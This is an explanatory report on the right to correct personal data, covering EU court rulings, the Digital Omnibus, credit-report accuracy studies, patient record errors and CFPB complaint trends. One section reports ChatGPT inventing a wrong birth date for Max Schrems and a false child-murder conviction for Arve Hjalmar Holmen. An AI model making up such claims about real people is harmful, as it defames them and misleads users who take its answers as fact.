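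A score is much easier to challenge if one of its inputs was false. If the bureau had calculated the Viennese borrower's score from a late payment that never happened, the score would be wrong even by the bureau's own method. The guidelines apply the right to rectification to both the inputs and the resulting profile, whereas Colorado's new law expressly excludes scores. Wachter and Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law still gives people too little control over what organisations infer about them. They proposed that controllers should have to show, before making high-risk inferences, that the data is relevant and the method is reliable. This requirement would directly address bad models, which can't be fixed by correcting one person's inputs.

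People also need to know how a score used their data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to understand which of their data the system had used and how. It might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result, but not simply to hand over a complex formula. If the credit company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

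This partly answers the 2017 complaint by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell that people might have to check every record to find the error that affected the decision. If the explanation shows that one late payment changed the outcome, the customer knows to check that record first. The same information could help a dishonest applicant choose which fact to lie about, which is a reason to check the important inputs against other records.

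### Abusive requests and the Digital Omnibus

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), issued on 19 March, holds that even a person's first request for access to their data can be excessive if the controller proves that they made it only to manufacture a claim for damages. A public record of many similar requests followed by claims can count as evidence. The case involved an Austrian resident who signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run German optician, and asked for access to his data thirteen days later. When the shop refused, he claimed at least €1,000 in compensation. The shop pointed to reports that he routinely did this to companies.

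The Court also held that people must show they actually suffered damage, and cannot receive compensation if their own conduct was the determining cause of that damage. It left the German court to decide whether this request was abusive. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, expects the threshold to be hard to meet in practice.

*Brillen Rottler* should not be a problem for a loan applicant looking for mistakes in their file, because the Court described access as a way to verify lawful processing and to exercise other rights, including rectification. The ruling also gives controllers little help against false corrections. Someone who wants a genuine default removed has a different motive from someone who wants to collect damages, and their request may look ordinary, so the controller has to check whether the default is real.

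The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would change the rules on both access and automated decisions. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. That would go against a 2023 ruling in which the Court of Justice let a patient obtain dental records for a possible malpractice claim. Refusing access could also prevent corrections, since a worker in a dispute with an employer may want the file both to find errors and to gather evidence.

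The Commission's text on Article 22 would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could make it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit. People could still contest these decisions, but more people might need to do so.

Turki reports that a study by Ponce Del Castillo and Le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases. In one, drivers had used access requests to get information from the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola that became important to their claims. The researchers thought similar workers would find it harder to succeed under the new rules. Their study is a legal argument from a trade-union body, not a forecast of court rulings, but the difficulty they describe is plausible because the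 company usually holds the evidence.

Member states have pushed back on parts of the plan. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise in the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. A June draft, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), made refusal of an access request depend on whether the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention, a test close to the one in *Brillen Rottler*.

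The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks on a final text can begin once Parliament settles its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected Parliament to do so in February. It first has to consider more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules, according to the campaign group noyb's *Ranking* (2026). The existing articles remain in force for now.

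### What happens when people make requests

There is very little evidence on how often rectification works. The studies mostly test access, the step before it. *Shattering one-way mirrors* (Ausloos and Dewitte, 2018) covers access requests that participants in Belgium sent to about 60 online services in the first half of 2017. None of the services gave a complete answer at the first attempt. In 87% of cases, participants had to take extra steps, such as sending reminders, before they got any reaction. Some companies only pointed to their privacy policy, and the operator of one popular search engine asked for help in finding the person's data.

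Several services mistook the access requests for erasure requests, and some deleted accounts that the person had only asked to see. Someone looking for an error could therefore lose the record before they could correct it. Although 82% of the privacy policies mentioned a right of correction, Ausloos and Dewitte did not test whether the companies honoured it. The sample was small and included only online services. It also predates the GDPR, which brought clearer duties and much larger fines, so response rates may be better today.

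European regulators reported more favourable findings in 2024, when they jointly reviewed how 1,185 controllers handled access requests. About two thirds of the participating regulators rated compliance as average to high. Much of the information came from the controllers' own accounts of their procedures, which are likely to be more flattering than what an unannounced customer request would show. Later joint reviews covered erasure in 2025 and transparency in 2026. None of the first five reviews, which began in 2022, concerned rectification.

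Complaints to regulators are an incomplete measure of how the right to rectification works in practice. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies, has regularly listed access, rather than rectification, as the most common subject of complaint. Even an exact count of rectification complaints would leave out people who got a correction without trouble and those who gave up. It would also combine requests for true corrections that a controller wrongly refused with requests for false ones that it was right to refuse. A better study would plant known errors in consenting people's records, request true and false corrections, and check months later whether each change had lasted.

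Researchers have studied access requests by impersonators more directly. In *GDPArrrrr* (2019), Pavur impersonated Knerr, with her consent, and sent access requests to about 150 organisations. He contacted them in two groups and used what the first disclosed to make his requests to the second more convincing. Of the 83 organisations that held data on her, 24% handed it over without verifying who was asking. Another 16% asked for identification that would have been easy to forge, while 39% demanded something stronger. About 3% misunderstood and said they had deleted her data.

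In *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"* (2019), Di Martino and colleagues found a similar weakness, obtaining personal data from 15 of 55 organisations. Neither study tested false corrections, and Pavur and Knerr targeted only one person. But an organisation that sends someone's file to a stranger, or deletes it at a stranger's request, would probably also let the stranger change an address. The disclosed file may also contain the answers to security questions used by other organisations.

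Stricter identity checks can require people who are worried about how a company handles their data to give it more. Some companies in the Ausloos and Dewitte study, for example, refused identity documents with parts covered up. Asking people to log in will often be better where they already have an account, since it reveals nothing new, but it does not help those whose data is held by a company they have never dealt with. Confirming who sent a correction also does not establish that the correction is true.

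### A false birth date in ChatGPT

In April 2024 noyb, which the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems co-founded, filed a complaint against OpenAI. OpenAI's ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Schrems told Fortune (2024) that he was that figure. In its announcement, *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), noyb also accused the company of being unable to say where the data came from. According to datenschutz notizen, OpenAI had answered Schrems's access request with account information only.

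OpenAI replied that it was technically impossible to correct Schrems's birth date. It offered instead to filter or block the data on certain prompts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. noyb objected that OpenAI could not block the date without also blocking everything else ChatGPT might say about him. Blocking is closer to erasure than to rectification, and it can also affect other people with the same name. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to produce certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had once falsely described as a convicted criminal.

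A bank can overwrite a birth date because its database has a field for one. A language model has billions of numerical weights, which are adjusted during training to predict text. When asked for a birthday, it generates a plausible date that may not appear in any document it learned from. OpenAI could correct the training text, but that would help only future models. Researchers can edit single facts in a model's weights, with mixed results. OpenAI could also have the model consult a corrected source before it answers, without changing the weights.

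The second complaint involved a far more damaging error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT about himself, it answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also included true details, such as his home town and the number of his children. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model.

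Regulators disagree about whether AI models contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that language models do not store it, so people can exercise their rights only over the inputs and outputs of a system that uses one. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, rejected such a general rule and said regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting such data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

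OpenAI cannot easily rely on either view. A sentence calling a named man a murderer is personal data about him, whatever the weights contain. The Board's extraction test also fits Holmen's case poorly, because the false conviction was never in the training data and so cannot be extracted from it. OpenAI might argue from *Nowak* that ChatGPT's purpose is to produce plausible text, not to keep accurate records. But in May 2024 a task force of the Board warned that users were likely to take the answers as fact, and that telling them the system was unreliable was not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

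Italy's regulator had taken a more pragmatic approach in April 2023, when it told OpenAI to let people request correction of false statements about them, or erasure if correction was not technically feasible. This is a sensible minimum, but it risks making erasure the standard response to every error.

The Digital Omnibus could make suppression more acceptable for sensitive data, such as health information. Under the Council's June draft, a developer that finds such data left over in a model would normally have to remove it. If removal was impossible or took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's answers. That provision does not cover an invented murder or a wrong birthday as such. noyb's *AI* (2026) attacks a broader clause in the October text that would generally treat the use of personal data for AI as a legitimate interest, but a company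 with a lawful reason to process data can still get the data wrong.

Both complaints have moved to Ireland. According to the timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, Austria's regulator first tried to settle the birth-date dispute, then decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible. The case reached the Irish regulator's complaint-handling unit in January 2025. By then OpenAI had sent a further reply to the access request, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. Ireland had also taken the lead on Holmen's complaint by June 2025, according to noyb. noyb still listed the birth-date case as pending in about December 2025, some 19 months after filing it, and Holmen's as pending in January 2026.

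## Studies that checked records with the people they describe

The most direct way to find out how often records are wrong is to go through them with the people they describe. In 2003 Congress ordered such a study of credit reports, and the Federal Trade Commission published the main results in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012). Researchers have also asked patients to look for mistakes in their medical records, and a doctor can often judge whether the patient is right.

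### A guided review of 2,968 credit reports

The agency drew a random sample from the files of the three big credit bureaus and mailed about 28,500 invitations. People with low credit scores replied less often, so it invited more of them and offered them $75 instead of $25, until the participants' scores roughly matched the national distribution. In total, 1,001 people reviewed 2,968 reports, nearly always one from each bureau.

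A trained helper went through the reports with each person by phone. This cleared up some apparent errors, such as when a participant had not recognised a company's name. If the person still thought that information of a kind that affects a score was wrong, the helper drafted a dispute letter for them to sign and post. At least eight weeks later, the researchers pulled new reports to see what the bureaus had changed. FICO then applied those changes to a copy of the original report and rescored it, so that ordinary events such as a new card balance could not affect the comparison.

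Of the 1,001 participants, 263 (26%) found at least one error that might affect a score. Bureaus changed at least one report for 206 people (about 20%), and 129 (13%) saw a score change. For 52 people (5%), a score rose enough to put them in a better band for car loans. In May 2012, FICO put the interest rate on a five-year car loan at about 3.7% for people in the top band and 17.3% for people in the lowest.

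Most of the changes were small. For more than half of the 129 people, no score changed by 20 points or more, and only about 1% of all reports gained 50 points or more. Among reports whose score changed, those that started between 720 and 779 changed the most, by 32 points on average, probably because a single false late payment affects a score more when the rest of the record is clean. Black participants made up 13% of the sample but 23% of those with a score change. The agency thought such racial differences probably arose because non-white participants had more debts in collection on their reports, and so more entries that could be wrong.

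Only 3.9% of the people invited took part. Participants resembled the others on most credit measures, but they had about twice as many accounts marked as under dispute. People who already suspected a mistake were probably more willing to join, which would raise the error rates. But some may have fixed their worst errors before the study began.

### What counted as a confirmed error

The study treated an error as confirmed if a bureau changed the report in response to the dispute. A change does not prove that the entry was wrong, because a bureau must also delete an entry if the furnisher never answers. The researchers could not tell those deletions from the ones that followed a real investigation. Under their strictest definition, which required the bureaus to deal with everything the person had disputed, 97 people (10%) had a confirmed error. Another 109 got some of what they asked for,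 and 56 got nothing.

Participants made identical complaints about 376 items to two or three bureaus at once, and the bureaus responded differently in about a quarter of those cases. This is a good reason to doubt their verdicts. One bureau might delete a debt that another kept, and unless they held different versions of the entry, one of them had either removed a true debt or kept a false one.

If every participant had been right about everything, scores would have risen on 11.6% of the reports instead of 6.6%. But some participants later admitted they were wrong. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission reported on 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 37 now accepted that the disputed information was correct, while 84 still believed that at least some of it was wrong. The 37 had changed their minds, since the survey separately counted the 42 people who planned to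 drop a dispute they still thought was justified. So at least 14% of the 262 people who had disputed something came to think that the record had been right, even though a trained helper had gone through it with them first.

The follow-up also found that deleted information had reappeared for only two people, about 1% of those whose reports the bureaus had changed.

The study was a poor test for errors that help people. Scores rose on 195 reports and fell on 16. Participants mostly disputed negative entries, and the helpers warned them that a dispute could lower their score. If disputing the only error a participant had found was likely to lower their score, the helper suggested asking FICO about the consequences before filing. This was fair to the participants, but it made errors in their favor less likely to be corrected. A lender therefore cannot learn from the study whether credit reports,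 on average, make borrowers look better or worse than they are. The study also excluded people whose only errors were in details such as an old address, and it did not cover accounts that were missing from a report.

### Why other credit surveys disagree

Earlier estimates of how often credit reports are wrong varied too widely to be of much use. A 1992 study for the credit bureaus' trade association implied that only 0.24% of rejected applicants were refused because of errors, but it counted only people who asked for their report, found the error and got the refusal reversed. A consumer group's 2004 survey found mistakes in 79% of reports, but it included trivial ones and its sample was not representative.

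The trade association also paid for a larger study, which the Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC), a consulting group, published in 2011. In this study, 2,338 people reviewed 3,876 reports, disputed what looked wrong and had their reports rescored. The approach was much the same as the government study's, but the figures were much lower.

| Share of all reports reviewed | PERC, 2011 | Federal Trade Commission, 2012 |
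|---|---|---|
| Person disputed information that could affect a score | 5.4% | 19.3% |
| Score rose after the dispute | 3.1% | 6.6% |
| Score rose by at least 25 points | 0.9% | 2% |
| Report moved to a better risk band | 0.5% | 2.2% |

Part of the gap comes from who took part, because people with high credit scores tend to find fewer errors. PERC recruited from a market research panel that it matched to the census, not to credit scores. As a result, 53% of its participants had a VantageScore (a rival to the FICO score) above 800, compared with 42% of people with credit files.

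The other big difference was that PERC's participants worked alone from a written guide, while the government study provided a helper who wrote the dispute letters. PERC's participants noticed possible errors that could affect a score in 12.1% of reports but disputed fewer than half of those reports. In the government study, 91% of people with something to dispute confirmed that they had posted their letters. The number of corrections a database receives can therefore understate the errors people notice, because many people will not pursue an error unless somebody makes it easy.

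Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013) defended PERC's work in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies*, arguing that the two studies broadly agree. They calculated that 1.9% of reports would have gained at least 25 points, almost the same share as in the government study, if the people who did not file a dispute had done as well as those who did. That assumption is probably too generous. Bureaus changed 86% of the reports that PERC's participants disputed, compared with 70% in the government study, as one would expect if people working alone pursue only their strongest claims. Even with a similar adjustment, the share of PERC's reports that moved to a better band rises only to about 1%.

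Turner and colleagues are right that people often confuse errors per report with errors per person. If a person has an error in only one of their three reports, the error rate is 100% when researchers count people but 33% when they count reports. Most of PERC's participants saw only one of their three reports, so its figures cannot show how many people have an error in at least one.

Consumer Reports, an American product-testing and advocacy organisation, got higher figures by asking volunteers to check their own credit reports. Ejaz (2021) told Congress that 34% of nearly 6,000 volunteers found an error, though only 11% found one in their account information. In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup Improving the Accuracy of Credit Reports* (2024), 44% of the people who managed to check a report found an error, and 27% found one about a debt.

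The 2024 survey does not show that credit reports got worse in three years. Consumer Reports worked on it with WorkMoney, a non-profit that helps people with living costs, and WorkMoney invited its members by text message. More than a third of the respondents had household incomes below $20,000. Nobody checked the errors they reported, and people who suspected a problem had more reason to respond.

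In a representative survey by Consumer Reports in January 2021, only 12% of those who had ever checked a credit report said they had found an error. In October 2023, the figure was 11%. These surveys avoid the bias of volunteer samples but probably miss many errors, since people who glanced at a report years ago may have overlooked a mistake or forgotten it. *Credit reports mistakes widespread*, from Which?, describes a British survey of 4,193 people that asked only about the past five years. Of those who had checked their report in that time, 32% had found a mistake. The shorter period may explain some of the difference from the American figures, but British credit files also differ from American ones.

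The newer representative surveys therefore do not replace the guided review of 2012. The Federal Trade Commission called its 2015 follow-up its final study on the subject, and Consumer Reports was still citing the 2012 results in 2024. Those results should be read as a historical baseline, because collection accounts made up about a third of the items that participants disputed, and the bureaus have since stopped listing medical debts that are paid, less than a year old or under $500.

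### Patients who read their own notes

Many patients can now read their doctors' notes online. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues sent a survey to 136,815 patients, and 29,656 responded (*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, 2020). One in five of those who had read a note said it contained a mistake, and 40% of those who reported a mistake considered it serious. The mistakes rated very serious most often concerned diagnoses, medical history and medications. Some notes described the wrong patient or the wrong side of the body.

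Two smaller surveys found somewhat lower rates. *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors in Their Personal Health Records* found that 79 of 445 patients (18%) had noticed errors, and *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information to Identify Potential Errors* found that 26 of 210 (12%) had. All three surveys counted what patients believed were errors, without having a clinician check each one, so they don't show how many of the patients' reports were right. Some are likely to be disagreements rather than errors. *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records in Mental and Somatic Health Care*, a Norwegian study, quotes a patient who asked a therapist to remove a description of them as "disinterested and absent". The therapist may have recorded a sincere impression, which a second doctor could not check.

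Some evidence suggests that patients' accounts are more accurate than their records. *Provider and information technology operations staff perspectives on the feasibility of writing patient-generated health data into the electronic health record* (2026) cites research in which about 95% of patients gave information that differed from their record in at least one place. The patients' accounts were about 90% accurate, and the records about 80%.

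Whether a hospital should side with the patient depends on how accurate the record is. Suppose these figures applied to 1,000 yes-or-no entries, and that patients' mistakes were unrelated to the record's. The patient would be right and the record wrong on 180 entries, and the reverse would be true of 80, so the patient would be right in 69% of disagreements. If the hospital then improved its records until they were 95% accurate, the same patients, just as honest and careful as before, would be right on 45 of the disputed entries and wrong on 95, so about two thirds of their corrections would be mistaken.

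Patients are well placed to check medication lists because they know which pills they actually take. In *An Observational Study to Evaluate the Usability and Intent to Adopt an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Medication Reconciliation Tool*, ten patients reviewed lists containing a total of 92 active medications before seeing their doctor. They changed 26 entries (28%), and every patient changed at least one. After the consultation, only one patient found a problem with the new list. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and a doctor who agrees with a patient may simply have taken the patient's word.

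A hospital can use patients' knowledge without letting them overwrite its records. *Risk factors for clinically relevant deviations in patients' medication lists reported by patients in personal health records* describes a Dutch system in which patients were invited, about two weeks before a visit, to check a list drawn from a national medication database. A health professional then validated their changes before the hospital's own record was updated. This arrangement is sensible for any database with an expert available, since patients can point out possible errors for the expert to assess and resolve.

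Few patients formally ask for corrections to their records. *Patients Managing Their Medical Data in Personal Electronic Health Records*, a review of earlier research, describes a study of six years of requests, in which about two patients asked for a correction for every 1,000 who asked to see their records. This is far fewer than the one in five who report a mistake in surveys, although the two groups are not directly comparable. Patients may ask so rarely partly because corrections are hard to get, as the Norwegian patients generally found.

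### When a false correction pays

Patients usually want their medical records to be right, because a false entry could lead to the wrong treatment. The people in the credit study had more to gain from a false claim, since removing a genuine default would have raised their scores. However, they had joined a research project for a small payment, and a helper questioned them before they filed anything. Bureaus changed 70% of the disputed reports in this study, but that doesn't mean they would confirm 70% of disputes from the general public or from a credit repair company's customers.

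Dishonest claims also differ from honest mistakes. A patient who misremembers a dose may give a number that is too high or too low, and will usually accept the correct one when a nurse reads it off the bottle. Someone who lies to get a loan will choose a value that helps them, preferably one the lender cannot easily disprove. A lender that tested its checks only on honest mistakes could greatly overestimate how many lies those checks would catch.

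A person can report reliably in one setting but not in another. A patient who carefully corrects the dose of a blood-pressure drug in their record before a check-up may still deny having smoked if a life insurer will read it.

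## Complaint and dispute data: who gets corrections, and how many requests are false

Most people who dispute an entry on their credit report want a loan, a home or a job, and some pay a company to write the dispute for them. Credit files and the complaint database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) contain evidence of millions of these requests. These records cover far more people than the accuracy studies did, but they generally show only what the person asked for and how a company responded, not whether the disputed entry was true.

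### Who disputes an entry

A lender that keeps reporting an account after the borrower has disputed it must flag the account as disputed. Sandler (2021), in *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, counted these flags in a CFPB sample of about five million anonymised credit records from one of the three big bureaus. Among accounts opened between 2012 and 2019, 2.1% of general-purpose credit cards had a flag at some point, compared with about 0.8% of car loans and student loans and 0.5% of store cards. Debts in collection had the highest rate, at almost 5%.

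Borrowers with flags were generally younger and had lower credit scores than other borrowers. For every type of loan except general-purpose cards, borrowers with flags were about twice as likely as others to have scores below 620. Flags were also much more common in majority-Black neighbourhoods.

| | Accounts with a flag, majority-White areas | Accounts with a flag, majority-Black areas | Average time on file before the flag | Behind on payments just before the flag |
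|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.3 years | 39% |
| Student loans | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.8 years | 33% |
| Credit cards | 2.5% | 4.7% | 2.1 years | 21% |
| Store cards | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.0 years | 38% |

Part of the gap reflects differences in credit scores, but some remained when Sandler compared people of similar age and credit score in areas of similar income. The credit card rate in every group of neighbourhoods is above the overall 2.1%. Sandler does not explain this, so the ratios between groups are probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

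People in majority-Black neighbourhoods may have more errors to dispute. They may also be more likely to find errors, because people with low scores get more rejection notices, which prompt them to check their reports. Or their lenders may leave flags in place for longer. Unless lenders' habits explain the whole gap, a bureau that rejects too many true disputes disproportionately harms people in these neighbourhoods.

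The time on file is easy to misread because the disputed information may be newer than the account. A borrower might dispute a month-old late mark on a car loan that has been on the report for two years.

Some evidence suggests that corrections are selective. Borrowers' scores rose by 3 to 13 points on average after a dispute flag appeared, compared with an average change close to zero in a typical quarter. But one in ten borrowers who filed disputes lost at least 30 points, and scores fluctuate a good deal even without a dispute.

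Dispute flags are a poor guide to how disputes end. About 40% of flagged student loans disappeared from the credit report within four years, but lenders often report student loans inconsistently, so many undisputed ones disappeared too. Flagged student loans were only about 30% more likely to disappear. More than 40% of flagged car loans closed within four years with the flag still attached, many because the borrower had paid off the loan.

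Sandler also had only one snapshot per quarter. If a borrower disputes an account in April and the lender fixes it in May, the June snapshot contains no flag. If the lender instead deletes the account in May, it disappears from the data without ever being flagged. The study therefore misses many of the fastest corrections but almost certainly counts disputes that last for months.

### Over 100 million disputed entries a year

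The three bureaus gave a fuller count of disputes to a House of Representatives subcommittee, whose chairman passed the figures to the CFPB in a letter (Clyburn, 2022). People disputed between 109 and 115 million credit report entries a year from 2019 to 2021. The number of people was much smaller, because one dispute letter can cover several entries and one debt can appear in all three bureaus' files. Equifax alone received about 14 million submissions a year.

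In 2021, Equifax and TransUnion each left about half of the disputed entries unchanged. But TransUnion deleted 24% of its disputed entries, while Equifax and Experian each deleted about 5%. The three companies hold similar files and receive many of the same disputes, so most of that gap probably comes from how they handle or classify disputes. Not all changes are corrections. Experian told the subcommittee that an "update" could just add a recent payment.

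TransUnion had 171 people working on disputes and complaints in 2021, or about one for every 220,000 disputed entries. Software or the furnishers must therefore have done nearly all the checking. TransUnion sent 80% of disputes to furnishers, Equifax 62% and Experian 54%.

### From 150,000 complaints to 5.8 million

Consumers can also complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company. The company has up to 60 days to give a final answer. Bureaus often treat the complaint as a dispute and investigate the entry.

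In 2019 the CFPB received about 352,000 complaints about financial products, including just over 150,000 about credit reporting. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 6,635,400. Of these, 5,806,800 concerned credit reports and similar files such as background checks, and 5,102,800 of those were about the three big bureaus. The agency excludes duplicates, but a person can name up to four companies in one session and each counts as a separate complaint, so one wrong debt can easily produce four complaints.

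A second federal count appears to show the opposite trend because the CFPB stopped sharing credit report complaints with the Federal Trade Commission, as Money's *Federal Agencies Are Quietly Burying Your Credit Report Complaints* explains. The commission's database recorded 1.3 million of these complaints for 2024 and fewer than 100,000 for 2025.

Complaints of all kinds to the CFPB nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, but the number of credit report entries people disputed directly with the bureaus rose by only about 2%. The direct dispute figures exclude letters that the bureaus threw away, which may have increased. Even so, much of the early growth in complaints probably came from people, or companies acting for them, switching to the CFPB's website, rather than from credit reports getting worse.

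Differences between states also suggest that errors alone don't explain the number of complaints. In 2025 the CFPB received about 463,000 credit reporting complaints from Georgia and 963 from Vermont, or roughly 43 and 1.5 per 1,000 residents. Georgians may well have more errors on their reports, but they are very unlikely to have 29 times as many.

In a June 2026 statement on its complaint system, the CFPB named several overlapping causes of the growth:

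- credit repair companies that use complaints as a business tool
- social media influencers who encourage followers to complain
- AI tools that may act on a person's behalf
- new businesses that try to raise scores by disputing accurate entries

The agency did not estimate how much each contributed. The CFPB (2022) cited market research that found as many as 46,000 credit repair companies in the United States, most run by one person. Its annual report also mentions that more people are complaining, that they name more companies per session and that more of them return to complain again.

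The agency had already warned in January 2023 that human-sounding letters from programs like ChatGPT would make it hard to tell whether a person or a machine had complained, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Issues 2022 Annual Report*. Knowing who wrote a letter is only limited help in identifying false disputes, because a person can use a chatbot to report a real error or write by hand to dispute an accurate record of a default.

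### Why two bureaus reported less relief

A company must label each complaint when it closes it. "Non-monetary relief" usually means that a credit bureau changed something on the person's report, while "explanation" means that it did not. ProPublica (2026), a non-profit news organisation, used these labels to compare the three bureaus. Experian provided relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and in less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax's relief mostly kept pace with its complaints.

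The CFPB sounded much more positive in its June statement, saying the bureaus had closed more than 1.3 million complaints with relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. Both accounts can be true because complaints of all kinds doubled between those years. If the three bureaus accounted for the same share of complaints in both years, their combined relief rate fell from about 53% to 41%. Nearly all the relief in 2025 must have come from Equifax and TransUnion.

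ProPublica linked the declines to the weakening of the CFPB. In February 2025 the agency's new acting director ordered it to stop nearly all work, and it later froze investigations and dropped enforcement actions. A lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, told ProPublica that only lawsuits and regulators make the bureaus try.

Equifax's case seems to support this explanation, since it was the only bureau whose relief held up and the only one under a consent order requiring changes to how it handles disputes. It agreed to the order, and to pay $15 million, days before the change of administration in January 2025. The order is a binding settlement that gives Equifax about a year to make many of the changes and then lasts five more years. According to ProPublica, Equifax must make online disputes easier, avoid relying on faulty information from creditors and stop automatically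 dismissing repeated disputes.

That is suggestive, but it is a comparison with a single company, and the order did not specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB. Experian also faced a pending CFPB lawsuit over its dispute handling, yet its relief rate fell furthest. It may have expected the suit to fail, but nobody outside the company knows. A high relief rate also doesn't prove that Equifax made the right decisions, because a bureau that is afraid to dismiss any complaint could delete many true debts.

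Earlier swings in the relief rate make it harder to judge the effect of dismantling the CFPB. In January 2022 the agency reported that relief had fallen from nearly 25% of certain complaints in 2019 to less than 2% in 2021. These complaints were about inaccurate entries or failed investigations, from people who said they had already tried to fix the problem. Relief recovered in 2022 after the agency publicly criticised the bureaus, so regulatory pressure probably works. But Experian reported relief in nearly half of such complaints in 2022, and in only about 20% of its complaints in 2024. The two figures cover somewhat different complaints, but a large part of Experian's decline seems to have come before 2025.

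The bureaus blame illegitimate complaints, especially from credit repair companies. More false complaints would lower the relief rate even if a bureau treated true ones the same as before. But if complaints to Experian doubled and every additional one was false, its rate should have fallen from 20% to 10%, not to below 1%. Equifax presumably received many of the same false complaints. The explanation fits TransUnion better, since its rate only halved.

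TransUnion also said it now sends third-party complaints that lack enough documentation to a different internal channel. If so, some corrections may no longer appear in the public data. Equifax did something similar from 2019 to 2021, when it closed many complaints with a promise to treat them as disputes and never told the CFPB the outcome. According to Clyburn's figures, Equifax updated or deleted 35% of the disputed entries in those complaints in 2021.

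The labels may also have changed meaning. For its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023), the CFPB took complaints from July 2022 in which people had sent the same text and attachments to all three bureaus on the same day, then searched the replies for words such as "update" and "delete".

| | Complaints | Labelled as relief | Reply suggests a change |
|---|---|---|---|
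| Equifax | 8,693 | 53 (0.6%) | 4,415 (51%) |
| Experian | 8,454 | 2,441 (29%) | 2,327 (28%) |
| TransUnion | 8,685 | 3,876 (45%) | 3,614 (42%) |

Equifax labelled almost none of its responses as relief, but judging by its letters, it made more changes than either competitor. The word search was crude, since it also counted replies saying that the disputed item was not on file. But it shows that a relief rate below 1% can result from labelling alone, which may partly explain Experian's figure for 2025. The CFPB said in June 2026 that some companies had been using different definitions of relief.

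Experian probably changed more than its labels. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) shows it returning more complaints with an "administrative" response, which companies use when they say they cannot act, for example because they suspect fraud. False complaints alone cannot explain Experian's fall, and weaker supervision is a plausible reason why it returned more of them. Measuring how many corrections people lost would require repeating the 2022 comparison on the letters that the bureaus sent in 2025.

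### Judging a dispute by its envelope

Bureaus don't have to investigate disputes that credit repair companies send on their own, so they look for signs that many letters came from the same place. Experian told the House subcommittee that it considered similar ink colours, fonts and wording. TransUnion's staff guide listed envelopes of the same size, colour and type. Equifax mentioned identical language in letters from the same postal code.

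Using such criteria, the bureaus discarded at least 13.8 million disputes between 2019 and 2021. The true number must be higher, because Experian kept no count and TransUnion supplied no figure for 2019. The Equifax portion is an estimate based on its statement that about 12% of its mail did not come directly from consumers.

The bureaus applied similar filters to complaints that the CFPB forwarded, although the agency says they must review those even if a third party helped. Under the criteria in one standard reply, a complaint was treated as coming from a credit repair company if it resembled at least 20 others within 45 days. The CFPB found that its own sample letters could trigger the filters. Experian also attributed nearly half of the complaints from identifiably unique sources to third parties.

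In a study that the bureaus commissioned, consultants estimated that 45% of complaints used a template. The trade association called this a sign that credit repair companies were involved. But shared wording only suggests a shared source, which could be a credit repair company, a legal aid clinic or the government's website, and it is very weak evidence of whether the debt is real.

After the bureaus relaxed these filters in 2022, they reported relief in more than 56% of complaints that received an individual reply, up from 14% under the strict filters. If the strict filters had been removing mostly baseless complaints, the rate should have fallen when they were relaxed. The CFPB compared only complaints handled by employees who had worked in both periods, so staff turnover does not explain the difference.

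This is the best available evidence that the filters worked badly, but it isn't conclusive. The bureaus relaxed the filters under public pressure from the regulator, and the same pressure may have made employees more willing to grant relief. The bureaus were also removing many medical debts from credit reports that year. Relief is only the bureau's decision, so some of the extra successes could have been false requests that the bureaus accepted.

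Rebecca Sheppard's case shows how a filter can reject a well-documented dispute. An accountant in Colorado, she found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report. The loan lowered her score by about 85 points and threatened her plan to move with her disabled father to a more accessible home. She disputed it directly with the bureaus twice, then complained through the CFPB in June 2025. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. According to ProPublica, none of them addressed the documents she had sent.

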